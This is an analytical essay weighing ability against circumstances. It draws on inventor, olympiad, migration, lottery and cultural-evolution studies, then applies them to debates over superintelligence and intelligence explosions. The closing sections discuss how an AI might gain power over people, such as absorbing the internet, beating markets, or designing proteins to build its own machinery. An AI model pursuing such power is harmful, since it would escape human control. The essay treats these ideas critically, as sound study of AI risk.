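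Better schools or richer parents would not obviously have such narrow effects. Knowing somebody who does the work seems a more likely cause. It may also partly explain another finding by Bell and colleagues, that children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely to become inventors as children born in Alabama.

Aghion and colleagues found that children of the best-paid parents in Finland were about ten times as likely to become inventors as children of the worst-paid. This is almost the same pattern as in the United States, even though Finnish incomes are fairly equal and university has been free for everyone born since the mid-1960s. The records cover about 1.45 million Finns born up to 1981, of whom 9,844 had obtained a patent. When the researchers compared people whose parents had similar education, the link with parental income was much weaker.

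Educated parents may simply be more able, so Aghion and colleagues used geography to separate the effect of education from that of ability. Finns who grew up near a university were more likely to take a degree, and during these decades the government opened new universities in places it chose partly by accident. The researchers could therefore compare children whose parents differed in education because they had grown up at different distances from a university. Having a parent with a master's degree still greatly raised a child's chance of becoming an inventor, and the results were similar among men whose IQ the army had measured. Towns near universities also tend to have better jobs, so distance is weaker evidence than a lottery would be. The researchers tried to account for this with detailed data on each municipality.

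In the 1970s, Finland introduced comprehensive schools in place of a system that sorted children into separate tracks and charged fees at some schools. Aghion and colleagues found that parents' education mattered much less for children who went through the new schools. Educated parents had apparently been providing something that the old schools gave to only some children.

Ability still matters. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), an earlier paper by the same four economists, studied it more directly and found that a high IQ raised a Finnish man's chance of inventing almost five times as much as a high-income father did. IQ still mattered in comparisons between brothers close in age. The home mattered too, since parents' education had a large effect of its own.

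Inventors also depend on the people they work with. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Jaravel, Petkova and Bell followed American inventors who had lost a co-inventor to an early death. Eight years later, the survivors earned about 4 percent less and produced 15 percent fewer patents, weighted by citations, than they otherwise would have, even though their own ability had not changed.

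### Mathematics olympiad contestants

The New York scores came from ordinary schoolchildren. Exceptional people might overcome obstacles that stop others, in which case circumstances would matter less as ability rises. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) tested this on 4,710 teenagers who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each country sends up to six contestants, and everyone attempts the same six problems, for a maximum of 42 points. Researchers can therefore use the scores to compare ability across countries, whatever mixture of talent and practice produced it. Agarwal and Gaule then looked up any doctorate, publications and citations each contestant later had in mathematics.

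Ability mattered a great deal even within this tiny group. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point scored was associated with 2.6 percent more publications and 4.3 percent more citations. Gold medallists who earned doctorates in mathematics were fifty times as likely as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments to win a Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize.

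Contestants from low-income countries, however, published about 29 percent less than contestants from high-income countries with the same score, and other mathematicians cited them about 43 percent less. Agarwal and Gaule report these gaps as 34 and 56 percent, which is somewhat too high because they read the percentages directly off a logarithmic scale, where a difference of 0.337 means about 29 percent fewer publications. Contestants from low-income countries were also 16 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics, a big difference when only about 22 percent of all contestants took one. The gaps were smaller for contestants from middle-income countries.

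If each olympiad point adds 0.026 to log publications, a contestant from a low-income country would need about 13 extra points to make up the disadvantage in publications, and about the same for citations. The standard deviation of scores was 11 points, so within this group, coming from a poor country was a bigger disadvantage than being one standard deviation lower in measured ability. The contestants cover only a small part of the range of human ability, since someone of average ability would score nothing at the olympiad wherever they were born.

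Agarwal and Gaule did not have a lottery, so they had to consider other explanations. Teenagers in poor countries might train harder for the olympiad because success brings them more opportunities, in which case their scores would overstate their ability. They did score slightly higher on average than contestants from rich countries, which fits this idea, although rich countries presumably have better training camps. Contestants from poor countries might also care less about mathematics for its own sake and prefer careers that pay better. The researchers searched online for the 2,272 medallists and did not find that those from poorer countries had more often gone into other academic subjects or visible jobs in industry. That makes it less likely that they had simply used their talent in other fields, but a web search can easily miss a well-paid job at home. Weak universities and lack of money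 probably explain a good part of the shortfall, though we can't tell from the study how much.

Agarwal and Gaule estimate that if contestants from poorer countries had been as productive as those from rich ones, the whole group would have produced about 10 percent more publications and 17 percent more citations. The gain is modest relative to the disadvantage, partly because half of the contestants already came from high-income countries.

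Some contestants changed their circumstances by emigrating. Agarwal, Gaulé and Smith (2021), in *Why U.S. Immigration Matters for the Global Advancement of Science*, found that medallists who moved to the United States were up to six times as productive as those who moved to other countries, even after accounting for their ability as teenagers. Not all of this difference can be due to America, because its universities choose whom to admit and know much more about applicants than an olympiad score. In a research brief on the same project, Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) report that 66 percent of contestants from developing countries dreamed of studying in the United States and 25 percent managed it. They calculate that removing barriers, mainly by funding these students, could raise the scientific output of future groups by 42 percent.

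### The same worker in another country

Moving also changes what people earn in jobs that need no special talent. In *The Place Premium*, Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett compared foreign-born workers in the United States with workers who had stayed in the same home countries. The two groups matched in country of birth and schooling, years of education, work experience and sex. The raw pay gap would still exaggerate the effect of moving if emigrants were more energetic or ambitious than people who stayed. After making several adjustments for this, the economists estimated that a typical Bolivian worker would earn 2.7 times as much in the United States for work of the same intrinsic productivity. Bolivia was the median among the countries they studied, and Nigeria had the highest ratio, at 8.4.

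*Bounding the Price Equivalent of Migration Barriers* (2016), a later paper by the same economists, calculates lower limits instead of best guesses for 42 home countries. For low-skilled men, barriers to moving were equivalent to an average loss of more than $13,700 per worker per year. These barriers include distance and language as well as immigration law, so changing visa rules alone would not necessarily gain workers the full amount.

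These effects are much larger than those of test scores. Suppose that within a country, someone whose income is one standard deviation above the average earns about twice as much as a person in the middle. Given the correlation of 0.23 between test scores and income, 15 extra IQ points would then go with about 17 percent more income, compared with the 170 percent the Bolivian gains by moving abroad.

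A worker who crosses the border gets better equipment and more reliable electricity, and works for a company that knows how to use both. Some of the wage gain doesn't come from producing more. A Nigerian barber may cut hair no faster in Houston than in Lagos, but his customers earn far more and can pay him more. The effect of place therefore combines many circumstances, and these wage comparisons can't show how much each contributes. They do show that a person can have a skill for decades and miss out on most of its potential value just because of where he is allowed to live.

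### Money on its own

Lotteries provide a good test of whether giving families money improves their children's prospects, and the results have given little support to the idea that opportunity is mainly wealth.

*Wealth, Health, and Child Development* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2016) used administrative records on Swedish lottery players. Among players with the same chance of winning, luck alone decided who received a large prize. The estimated effects of winning on children's school performance and later tests of skill were close to zero, and the sample was large enough to rule out anything substantial. This suggests that wealth itself does not explain the usual correlation between family wealth and children's success. The prizes did not lead to better careers for the parents either. A separate study of Swedish players by Cesarini and others found that winners earned slightly less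 from work afterwards because they chose to work less.

Sweden has free schools and universities and a generous welfare state, so most of what money could buy for a child's education was already available to families who lost the lottery. Georgia in 1832 had none of these. That year the state held a lottery for land that had belonged to the Cherokee, and nearly every adult white man took part. A winning ticket was worth close to the median wealth. Bleakley and Ferrie (2016), in *Shocking Behavior*, used census records to follow the families for fifty years. Winners had slightly more children than losers but were no more likely to send them to school. Their sons were no richer or more literate than the losers' sons, and their grandchildren did no better at school.

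This is hard to reconcile with the idea that lack of money held these families back. It may partly reflect the time and place, since a farmer with little use for an educated son, or no school within reach, had no reason to spend his winnings on schooling. But that would mean money could help only in combination with something else. The winners also kept their old neighbours and level of education, which usually differ from those of a family that has been rich for generations.

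Adoption changes a child's whole family environment, not only the family's wealth. Fagereng, Mogstad and Rønning (2021), in *Why Do Wealthy Parents Have Wealthy Children?*, studied more than 2,000 children born in Korea whom Norwegian couples had adopted as infants. The adoption system assigned children to approved couples effectively at random, so babies who went to wealthy homes had no inborn advantage over the others. For every extra $10,000 of wealth that the adoptive parents had, the child had about $2,250 more as an adult. Children whose adoptive parents invested in shares were also more likely to do so themselves.

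The Norwegian and Georgia studies examined different treatments, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. A winner in Georgia received a single windfall and remained the same parent in every other way. A Korean child adopted into a wealthy Norwegian home got parents who had usually accumulated money and knew how to manage it, and also received any gifts they made. Parents can pass on wealth without making their children more able or productive. Couples also had to satisfy an adoption agency, and this screening excluded the poorest and most troubled homes, so the study provides little evidence about how severe deprivation affects a child.

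Sacerdote (2007), in *How Large Are the Effects from Changes in Family Environment?*, studied Korean children adopted by American families. The parents' education and the number of children in the family were better predictors of how the children turned out than the parents' income was. Similarly, in the Finnish study of inventors, much of the apparent effect of parental income disappeared once the economists controlled for education.

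The claim that rich people succeed because they have money is therefore too simple. The evidence is strongest for the effects of the country people work in, what their parents know, what their schools offer and whom they meet. Money can help people obtain all of these, but the lottery winners' experience suggests that people often don't use it that way, or can't.

### How ability and opportunity multiply each other

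Extra skill was worth more to Ruth than to Tom because she had more capital, and the evidence on inventors shows a similar pattern. In the New York data, a high mathematics score raised the chance of inventing a lot for children from rich families and very little for children from poor ones. *The Social Origins of Inventors* found that in Finland a high IQ did more to make someone an inventor if his father had a high income.

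The olympiad figures can illustrate the same relationship. Ten extra points would raise a contestant's publications by about 30 percent. A contestant from a rich country who would otherwise have written ten papers would write three more, while an equally able contestant from a low-income country, who would otherwise have written about seven, would write only two more. This is not independent evidence, because Agarwal and Gaule's logarithmic scale assumes that ability has the same percentage effect everywhere. The New York result is more striking. Even the percentage effect of a high score nearly vanished for poor children, so something close to a bottleneck seems to have held them back.

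The benefit of money may also depend on what else a person has. In *Up from Poverty?*, a companion study of the Georgia lottery, Bleakley and Ferrie found that winners were richer on average eighteen years later, but mainly because some men had moved from the middle of the wealth distribution to the top. The number of poor men hardly changed. A free plot of land apparently helped most when a man already had the skill, health or savings to use it.

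If ability and opportunity multiply each other's effects, the most able people lose the most, in absolute terms, from poor circumstances. Studies that compare people with equal scores miss most of this loss. Agarwal and Gaule report that high-income countries, with about 15 percent of the world's population, supplied 48 percent of the olympiad contestants and 64 percent of the gold medallists. Every contestant from a poor country had already found a teacher, a competition and a place on a national team, so the studies leave out equally talented children who never did and therefore have no score.

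## Did humans come to dominate through brains or through accumulated culture?

These studies cover only humans, and the difference between an olympiad gold medallist and an average adult is presumably small compared with the difference between either of them and a chimpanzee. People who expect a superintelligence to be extremely powerful therefore often compare species instead. Human brains are about three times as large as those of the other great apes, and humans are somewhat cleverer. Yet humans live all over the planet and decide how much forest chimpanzees keep. If a moderate cognitive advantage gave humans this much power, they argue, a system with a similar advantage over humans should be vastly more powerful than humans are.

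The post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls this comparison, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have used, "pretty compelling" but objects that it is a sample of one. At least below the human level, being cleverer doesn't reliably make a species more successful. Rats live almost everywhere people do, though nobody thinks they are cleverer than chimpanzees, which live only in tropical Africa. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) mention in *The cultural niche* that the only land mammal besides humans to spread from southern Asia to Australia was a rodent.

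### The long delay

The timing of human success also weakens the argument. The writer David Chapman, in his book *Better without AI*, points out that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. The technologies that made humans powerful began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and the industrial revolution came far too quickly for a rise in inborn intelligence to explain it. If human power grew enormously while human brains stayed much the same, something else must explain the growth. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, thinks it was culture, meaning the tools, techniques and habits that people learn from one another and pass on with small improvements.

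Chapman is clearly right about the industrial revolution. An English miner in 1850 had the same kind of brain as his great-great-grandfather, but he had steam engines. Chapman's claim about prehistory is too strong. According to Boyd and colleagues, people whose ancestors came from the tropics had reached the latitude of Moscow by 40,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, where it was too cold for a chimpanzee to survive. Genetic adaptation played only a small part. Either people were clever enough to work out how to live in each new place, or they built up the necessary knowledge over generations.

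### Surviving in the Arctic

The psychologist Steven Pinker and others emphasise cleverness. They think humans can reason about cause and effect well enough to invent whatever tools a place requires, and then share them. Boyd and colleagues doubt this, and ask readers to imagine being marooned one November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where the winter months average −25 to −35 °C. The Inuit there wore caribou-skin parkas sewn with needles finer than the thread. They built snow houses with long entrance tunnels that kept the inside at 10 to 20 °C, and burned seal fat in stone lamps because there were no trees. They hunted seals in teams, each man waiting motionless over a breathing hole, sometimes for hours. Someone who worked out how to make the clothes but not the lamp or the harpoon would probably still have died.

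Sir John Franklin's expedition was an accidental test of this question. It was the best-equipped in the history of British polar exploration, with a large library and food for three years, and in 1846 the ice trapped its two ships at King William Island. The men had about two years to learn how to live there, and they all died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for almost a thousand years. When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, he learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

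Franklin's situation was harder than Amundsen's. He had more than a hundred men to feed, while Amundsen had six, in a country where even the Inuit lived in small groups. Scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning had also weakened Franklin's men. But Boyd and colleagues note that many other stranded explorers have died or suffered terribly in places where local people lived well, and that survivors often owed their lives to those people's hospitality.

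Even people who grew up in the Arctic could lose this knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found that the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears, couldn't hunt caribou, and caught few of the plentiful fish in the streams. They remembered that these tools existed but could not make them. They needed kayaks and had normal human intelligence, but they had not reinvented them in about forty years. Around 1862, migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced the lost tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their shrinking population began to grow.

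Many useful practices also work without anyone understanding them. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* repeats Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste still do serious harm over the years. A clever cook could sensibly conclude from the taste that the root was safe and stop too early, and the remaining cyanide would slowly poison the family.

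Luck contributes too. Hunters in West Greenland couldn't shoot from their kayaks, because the boats veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a hunter called Jens Reimer fixed a half-submerged wooden plate to his stern to imitate a European rudder, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters made crude copies and, out of embarrassment, hid them under the water, where they turned out to work. Fifty years of small improvements produced the modern kayak keel.

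### The dispute over Tasmania

Tasmania is the most famous and most disputed case of lost technology. Rising seas cut it off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) argues that the Tasmanians had lost skills because they had too few people to learn from. At one site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from about 3,500 years ago onwards. Fish bones disappear around the same time, though Henrich acknowledges a suggestion that the earlier ones came from the stomachs of seals.

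His model explains how this could happen to people with perfectly good brains. Each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most fall short, but their results vary, and in a large group somebody will probably match or beat the teacher. In each generation the group's average skill changes by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where α is how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher and β is how widely the learners' results vary. Suppose β is 1. A skill with an α of 7 then needs about 620 learners to keep it from declining, and a harder skill with an α of 9 needs about 4,600. A group of 5,000 can keep both. If the sea isolates 1,000 of them, those people can go on improving the easier skill, but they will gradually lose the harder one, although nobody has become less intelligent.

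*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects both the model and the history. Bone points are the only artefact that the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Later Tasmanians still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. The model also assumes that learners seek out the most skilled person, but children in small societies learn a great deal from their parents. If they learned only from their parents, group size would make no difference. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other explanation for complex tools, and only two of them supported population size. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that, among hunter-gatherers,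 the risk of running out of food or other resources predicts complex tools better than population density does.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the model needs only a little copying of successful people on top of learning from parents. They also objected that census figures are the wrong measure for groups that exchange ideas with their neighbours, and cited laboratory experiments in which larger groups built up more skill. Not all experiments have found this. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing the work of earlier participants. Flight distances improved over the generations when each person saw one predecessor's planes, but not when they saw those of two or four, perhaps because that was too much to keep in mind.

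Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and wrote that little depends on it theoretically. That is fair, but it makes Tasmania a poor example. The Polar Inuit are a better one, because visitors recorded which tools were missing and what happened when the tools came back.

### Two-year-olds and apes

If culture made humans powerful, young children should be unusually good at learning from other people, even before they are much better than apes at anything else. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this by giving physical and social tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included keeping track of hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and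 solving a problem after watching a demonstration.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick as a tool | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

This result counts against the idea that humans are simply better than apes at all kinds of thinking. But the children also beat the chimpanzees on the three causal tasks that didn't involve using a tool, so Herrmann and colleagues suggest that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. We can also learn little about adults from this comparison, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their mental development ahead of them. The disagreement is about how much of that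 development comes from a growing brain and how much from being taught.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) argue in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that such comparisons are unfair to apes. The children had grown up in homes where people constantly point at things, while the apes had grown up in sanctuaries and a care centre. The two groups also differed in age and in how the researchers recruited and tested them. In an earlier study by another team, children were better than apes at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects, but the two apes raised by humans did about as well as the children. Upbringing could therefore account for part of the social gap that Herrmann and colleagues found. It would not explain why wild apes, who bring up their own young, have never developed anything like a kayak.

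### Why culture needs brains

*Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* recounts some primatologists' complaint that researchers take culture for granted in humans but demand proof of it in apes. Apes do have simple traditions, but Boyd and colleagues know of no convincing case in which another species has accumulated, over generations, a technique too complex for an individual to learn alone. Apes also seem to do very little deliberate teaching, according to *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans*.

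Copying alone is not enough to produce a culture like the Inuit's. In the models that Boyd and colleagues describe, the first imitators do well because they avoid the effort of finding things out themselves. As imitators become more common, they increasingly copy other imitators, and in a changing environment what they learn is more often out of date. Imitation spreads until it has no advantage left, and the population ends up no better adapted than before. Culture makes the population better adapted on average only if learners are more selective, for example by copying when their own evidence is poor, improving on what they copy, or choosing successful teachers, all of which take some cognitive ability.

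This suggests a threshold, and Henrich's formula shows how sharp it could be. If β is 1, poor copyists with an α of 20 would need about 270 million learners to maintain a skill that better copyists, with an α of 7, could maintain with 620. A moderate improvement in the brain could therefore separate a species that accumulates almost no culture from one that eventually builds spacecraft. That accumulation would take a long time and need no further change in the brain, which is roughly what happened. So Chapman's delay is weaker evidence against the importance of brains than it first appears.

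But a threshold also weakens the chimpanzee argument, because a species can cross it only once. If humans' advantage came from gaining the ability to accumulate culture, a system that already has that ability might not get another jump of the same size from being cleverer. Defenders of the argument reply that humans, as the first species to cross the threshold, were probably only just over it, since otherwise they would have started accumulating culture sooner. If so, humans may be rather bad at accumulating knowledge compared with what is possible.

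### Clever neighbours

If people owe most of their abilities to those around them, their group's ability might matter more than their own. In *Hive Mind*, the economist Garett Jones (2015) makes this argument about countries. He starts from what he calls the paradox of IQ, which is that differences in IQ predict only modest differences in wages within a country, but differences in average scores between countries go with massive differences in productivity. His explanation is that people with higher scores are, on average, more patient and cooperative, so everyone benefits from living among them.

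The large pay rises of workers who move to the United States fit this theory, but they fit explanations based on equipment or laws equally well. Wealth may also cause high scores. *Hive Mind* (2016), Bayesian Investor's review of the book, notes that the rise in average scores over time in many countries hints that growing wealth raises them. The review's best evidence that high scores lead to wealth is that Hong Kong and Taiwan already had high scores in the 1960s, before they became rich.

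The scores themselves have a more serious problem. Research on national IQ has relied heavily on a database by the psychologist Richard Lynn. BBC Science Focus' *'It's rigged'* describes a 2010 study which concluded that Lynn had selectively included low-scoring studies of African countries and discarded higher-scoring ones. In the same article, the psychologist Robert Sternberg objects that tests depend too much on culture to compare countries fairly. Rebecca Sear, a psychologist at Brunel University of London, told Retraction Watch in *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database* that the database has "absolutely no scientific merit whatsoever". Her campaign had by then led to two retractions. Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a ‘public health warning?’* (2024) covers the retraction of a paper that used Lynn's figures to link national IQ to infectious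 disease.

Jones also cites mathematics and literacy tests, which don't depend on Lynn's choices. But those tests measure schooling, and rich countries can afford more of it. People still plausibly benefit from able colleagues, as the evidence on inventors who lost a co-inventor suggests, but we can't use national test scores to determine how large that benefit is or whether it exceeds the benefit of one's own ability.

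### What an AI would inherit

An AI doesn't have to build up its culture from nothing. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, compares human imitation to pre-training, in which a language model learns from an enormous amount of text. A model can learn from texts on chemistry, law and engineering as well as anthropologists' accounts of Netsilik clothing, which is far more than any person could read. Developers can also copy a trained model exactly. In Henrich's formula, perfect copying would make α zero, so even a tiny group would never lose a skill, and an epidemic among the experts would do no damage as long as a copy survived. If sharing and storing knowledge made humans powerful, AI could be much better at it than humans.

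*Limits to Learning* nevertheless predicts that a shortage of data will hold AI back. The Go program AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience within days because it could play unlimited games against itself. Most real-world tasks don't allow such rapid practice, and people usually fail several times before they succeed at something new. This is a good reason to expect slower progress where experiments are slow, but a weaker one in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check many results. The essay also describes the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees as "small to none", which is hard to believe because no ape raised among humans has learned algebra.

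Chimpanzees couldn't read human books, but people competing with an AI can read everything in its training data and use AI systems of their own. To gain power over people, the AI would have to use this shared knowledge better than they do, add to it faster, or organise more cooperation.

Humans became powerful by combining intelligence with a growing stock of knowledge and many people to work with. We can't tell from human history which of these would limit an AI, because an AI has them in such different proportions. Franklin's men had hands, tools and each other, but lacked knowledge that their neighbours could have given them. An AI might start with nearly everything people have written down and as many copies of itself as the available computers can run, but still lack the skills nobody wrote down, the results of experiments nobody has done, and people willing to carry out its plans.

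## Do the limits on clever people apply to a superintelligence?

The best-known argument that these limits apply to a superintelligence comes from François Chollet, the AI researcher who thinks the environment is currently the bottleneck. In a 2017 essay, he argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI slightly better than people at designing AI designs a better one, and so on until humans are far behind. But most of his argument applies to any very intelligent agent, however it came to exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about self-improving AI since the 1990s, answered the essay passage by passage in a reply published by MIRI, a research institute.

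### Chollet's argument

The part of the essay that matters here has four steps:

1. Intelligence works only as part of a situation, which includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture.
2. People with very high IQs do not gain power in proportion to their IQs.
3. So the environment, not the brain, is what now limits clever people.
4. A superhuman brain in a human body in today's world would therefore achieve little more than a clever human does.

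On the Lex Fridman Podcast, François Chollet illustrated this with Einstein, a genius who encountered a big problem at the right time. Otherwise, Einstein might have stayed a patent clerk. Chollet thinks many people alive today are probably geniuses who never had such an encounter. The olympiad contestants from poor countries lend his view some support.

The conclusion also depends on assuming that whatever holds back a person with an IQ of 160 would hold back a far greater intelligence just as much. Yudkowsky spends most of his reply attacking that assumption.

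### How much experience does a mind need?

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) defend a scholarly version of the claim about situations, arguing that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context because the agent's performance will generally change if the context does. Yudkowsky objects to Chollet's inference that general intelligence doesn't exist, but he doesn't dispute that minds need environments and knows of no major writer in the field who does.

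Chollet bases that inference partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method of solving problems beats chance when we average over all possible problems. But most possible problems come from worlds without any pattern, and ours has plenty. Yudkowsky explains the difference with forecasters who predict a coin that may be biased. One of them always gives heads a 73 percent chance, which is perfect for one particular coin and bad for most others. Another follows Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a chance of

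(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

of landing heads. That is 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. Within a couple of hundred tosses, Laplace's rule does about as well on the 73 percent coin as the forecaster who knew the answer from the start, and it can also learn a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time. Neither forecaster would notice a coin that kept landing heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, but a person soon would.

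Yudkowsky's reply succeeds on this point because some minds are more general than others in any world that has patterns, and the theorem does not rule out a machine that is more general than a person.

Chollet also mentions children who grow up without human company and can no longer learn a language when they rejoin other people. Yudkowsky compares this to eyesight. The part of the brain that handles vision needs light in childhood to develop properly, but light was always there, so brains never evolved to develop without it. The same goes for human company. These children show that human brains need a lot of help from other people, but not how much a different kind of mind would need.

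Yudkowsky's favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, which became far better at Go than any human after only three days of playing against itself. He says that even if a mind needs some experience, we can't conclude that it needs a lot, or that getting it takes three decades rather than three days.

That is correct, but we also can't conclude that it needs only a little experience. Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) raises the same concern as *Limits to Learning*, that practice at most real-world tasks is slow and costly. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the similar objection that an AI would need millions of examples of people doing every job, and concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion but not prevent it. The amount of experience needed is an empirical question, and Yudkowsky has only shifted the burden of proof back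 to Chollet.

### What clever people can't tell us

Chollet writes that "exceptional intelligence does not, on its own, confer you with proportionally exceptional power". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. These examples show that great intelligence can have great effects, but they leave out the highly intelligent people who had no such effects. Boaz (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet and mentions William James Sidis, an American child prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and later worked as a clerk. The modest correlation between test scores and income also supports Chollet's claim.

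Yudkowsky's stronger reply is that humans differ very little from one another compared with how much minds could differ. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. He also couldn't have had a complicated mental ability that everyone else lacked. If such an ability needed ten genes and half the population had each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for evolution to build up the ability piece by piece. Complicated brain machinery must therefore be nearly universal among humans, and geniuses have slightly better versions of the standard parts.

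If that is right, we can't infer the limits of intelligence from human geniuses. Even the cleverest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but that was no guide to whether another animal could reach the moon. AlphaGo Zero invented Go strategy alone and then beat the world's masters, which no human could have done.

This defeats Chollet's inference from clever people to superhuman machines, but it doesn't show that the machines would be powerful. Yudkowsky says he can easily imagine worlds in which a brain a hundred times the size of von Neumann's would achieve enormous things, while von Neumann himself was no more impressive than he was in ours. We can just as easily imagine worlds in which the larger brain wouldn't achieve such things. Von Neumann's career would look much the same in both kinds of world, so it is little evidence of which kind we live in.

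Other parts of Yudkowsky's reply are mostly questions. He asks why a superintelligence couldn't absorb the internet, beat the stock market, or design proteins and use them to build its own machinery, after which it would hardly need the human economy. Chollet has no proof that these things are impossible, but Yudkowsky's questions shift the burden of proof to him without demonstrating that a superintelligence could do them.

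Yudkowsky and Chollet disagree less than they seem to about whether brains are a bottleneck. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers thinking a thousand times faster while using ordinary computers, and guesses that progress might become fifty times faster. Chollet said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people can certainly speed up any problem-solving process, but that some other part of the system then becomes the bottleneck. Both expect faster thinking to help and other things to limit the gain, but they disagree about how large the gain would be, which depends on the supply of equipment and experiments.

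### Two formulas for success

Some invented numbers show why it is so hard to extrapolate from people. Suppose success depends only on ability, I, and wealth, W. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that

success = I + 2W.

When quantities are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add. Ability contributes 1 and wealth contributes 2² = 4, so ability explains 20 percent of the variance in success between people. A sociologist would rightly report that wealth explains four times as much as ability.

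In this model, an agent with average wealth and ability 20 standard deviations above the human average would have a success score of 20. The richest of eight billion people should be a little more than 6 standard deviations above average in wealth, so with average ability that person would score about 12.6. The most successful person, who would be both rich and able, would score about 14. The agent would be more successful than everyone alive, even though wealth matters more than ability for human success.

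Suppose instead that success is the lesser of I and W, so that people can't use more ability than their wealth supports. The agent's wealth is 0, so its success is 0, the same as that of a person with average ability and average wealth. Its extra intelligence has achieved almost nothing, and the quarter of humanity that is above average in both does better than the agent.

Ability explains more of the differences between people under the second formula, even though an enormous amount of ability would help less there. A straight-line relation with ability accounts for about 37 percent of the variation in success when success is the lesser of I and W, compared with 20 percent when it is I + 2W. So we can't use the share that ability explains among humans to judge what an enormous amount of ability would do.

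(Like an IQ of 1,000, this isn't something a test could measure. The number just stands for far more ability than any human has.)

A researcher with good human data could tell these two formulas apart. Under I + 2W, extra ability helps a poor person as much as a rich one, but under the lesser of I and W, it doesn't help anyone whose wealth is already the lower number. The second formula seems to fit the New York mathematics scores better, since they hardly predicted invention among poor children.

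The main difficulty is that many formulas give nearly the same results for people but very different results for anything beyond the human range. Suppose success is I + 2W, but more ability stops helping beyond 4 standard deviations above average. About one person in 30,000 is that able, so even records on 350,000 men, like those from Finland and Norway, would include only about eleven of them. The cap would lower these men's success by about 0.2 points on average, in a population where the standard deviation of success is 2.2. An army test that puts the top 4 percent in one category couldn't identify them. No researcher would notice the cap, but it would cut the superintelligence's success from 20 to 4, a score that nearly 4 percent of people exceed.

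A formula under which ability suddenly becomes far more valuable above 4 standard deviations would be just as hard to detect. Testing everyone on earth would help little, because only about eight living people should be more than 6 standard deviations above average, and none should be anywhere near 20. To choose between the formulas, we need either a theory of why ability leads to success or evidence from outside the human range.

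Go provides some evidence of that kind, but only about ability. Both players have the same board and all the stones they need, so AlphaGo Zero's victories can't show whether ability makes up for a lack of resources. The second formula also assumes that the agent's wealth stays fixed. If the agent could use its ability to get richer, every unit of wealth would add a full unit of success until it reached 20, so an AI's success would depend heavily on whether it could do this in practice.

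### Would intelligence keep growing?

Both formulas assume that an agent so much more intelligent than humans could exist. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but sees no good reason to expect self-improvement to make it hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent soon afterwards.

Much of the dispute concerns an equation of Bostrom's, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort divided by the difficulty of making further improvements. If the AI does the design work, the effort equals its intelligence, I, which starts at 1.

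| Difficulty of improvement | Growth rate | Intelligence at time 0.9 | Intelligence at time 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls as 1/I | I² | 10 | Infinite |
| Stays at 1 | I | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Rises as I | 1 | 1.9 | 2 |

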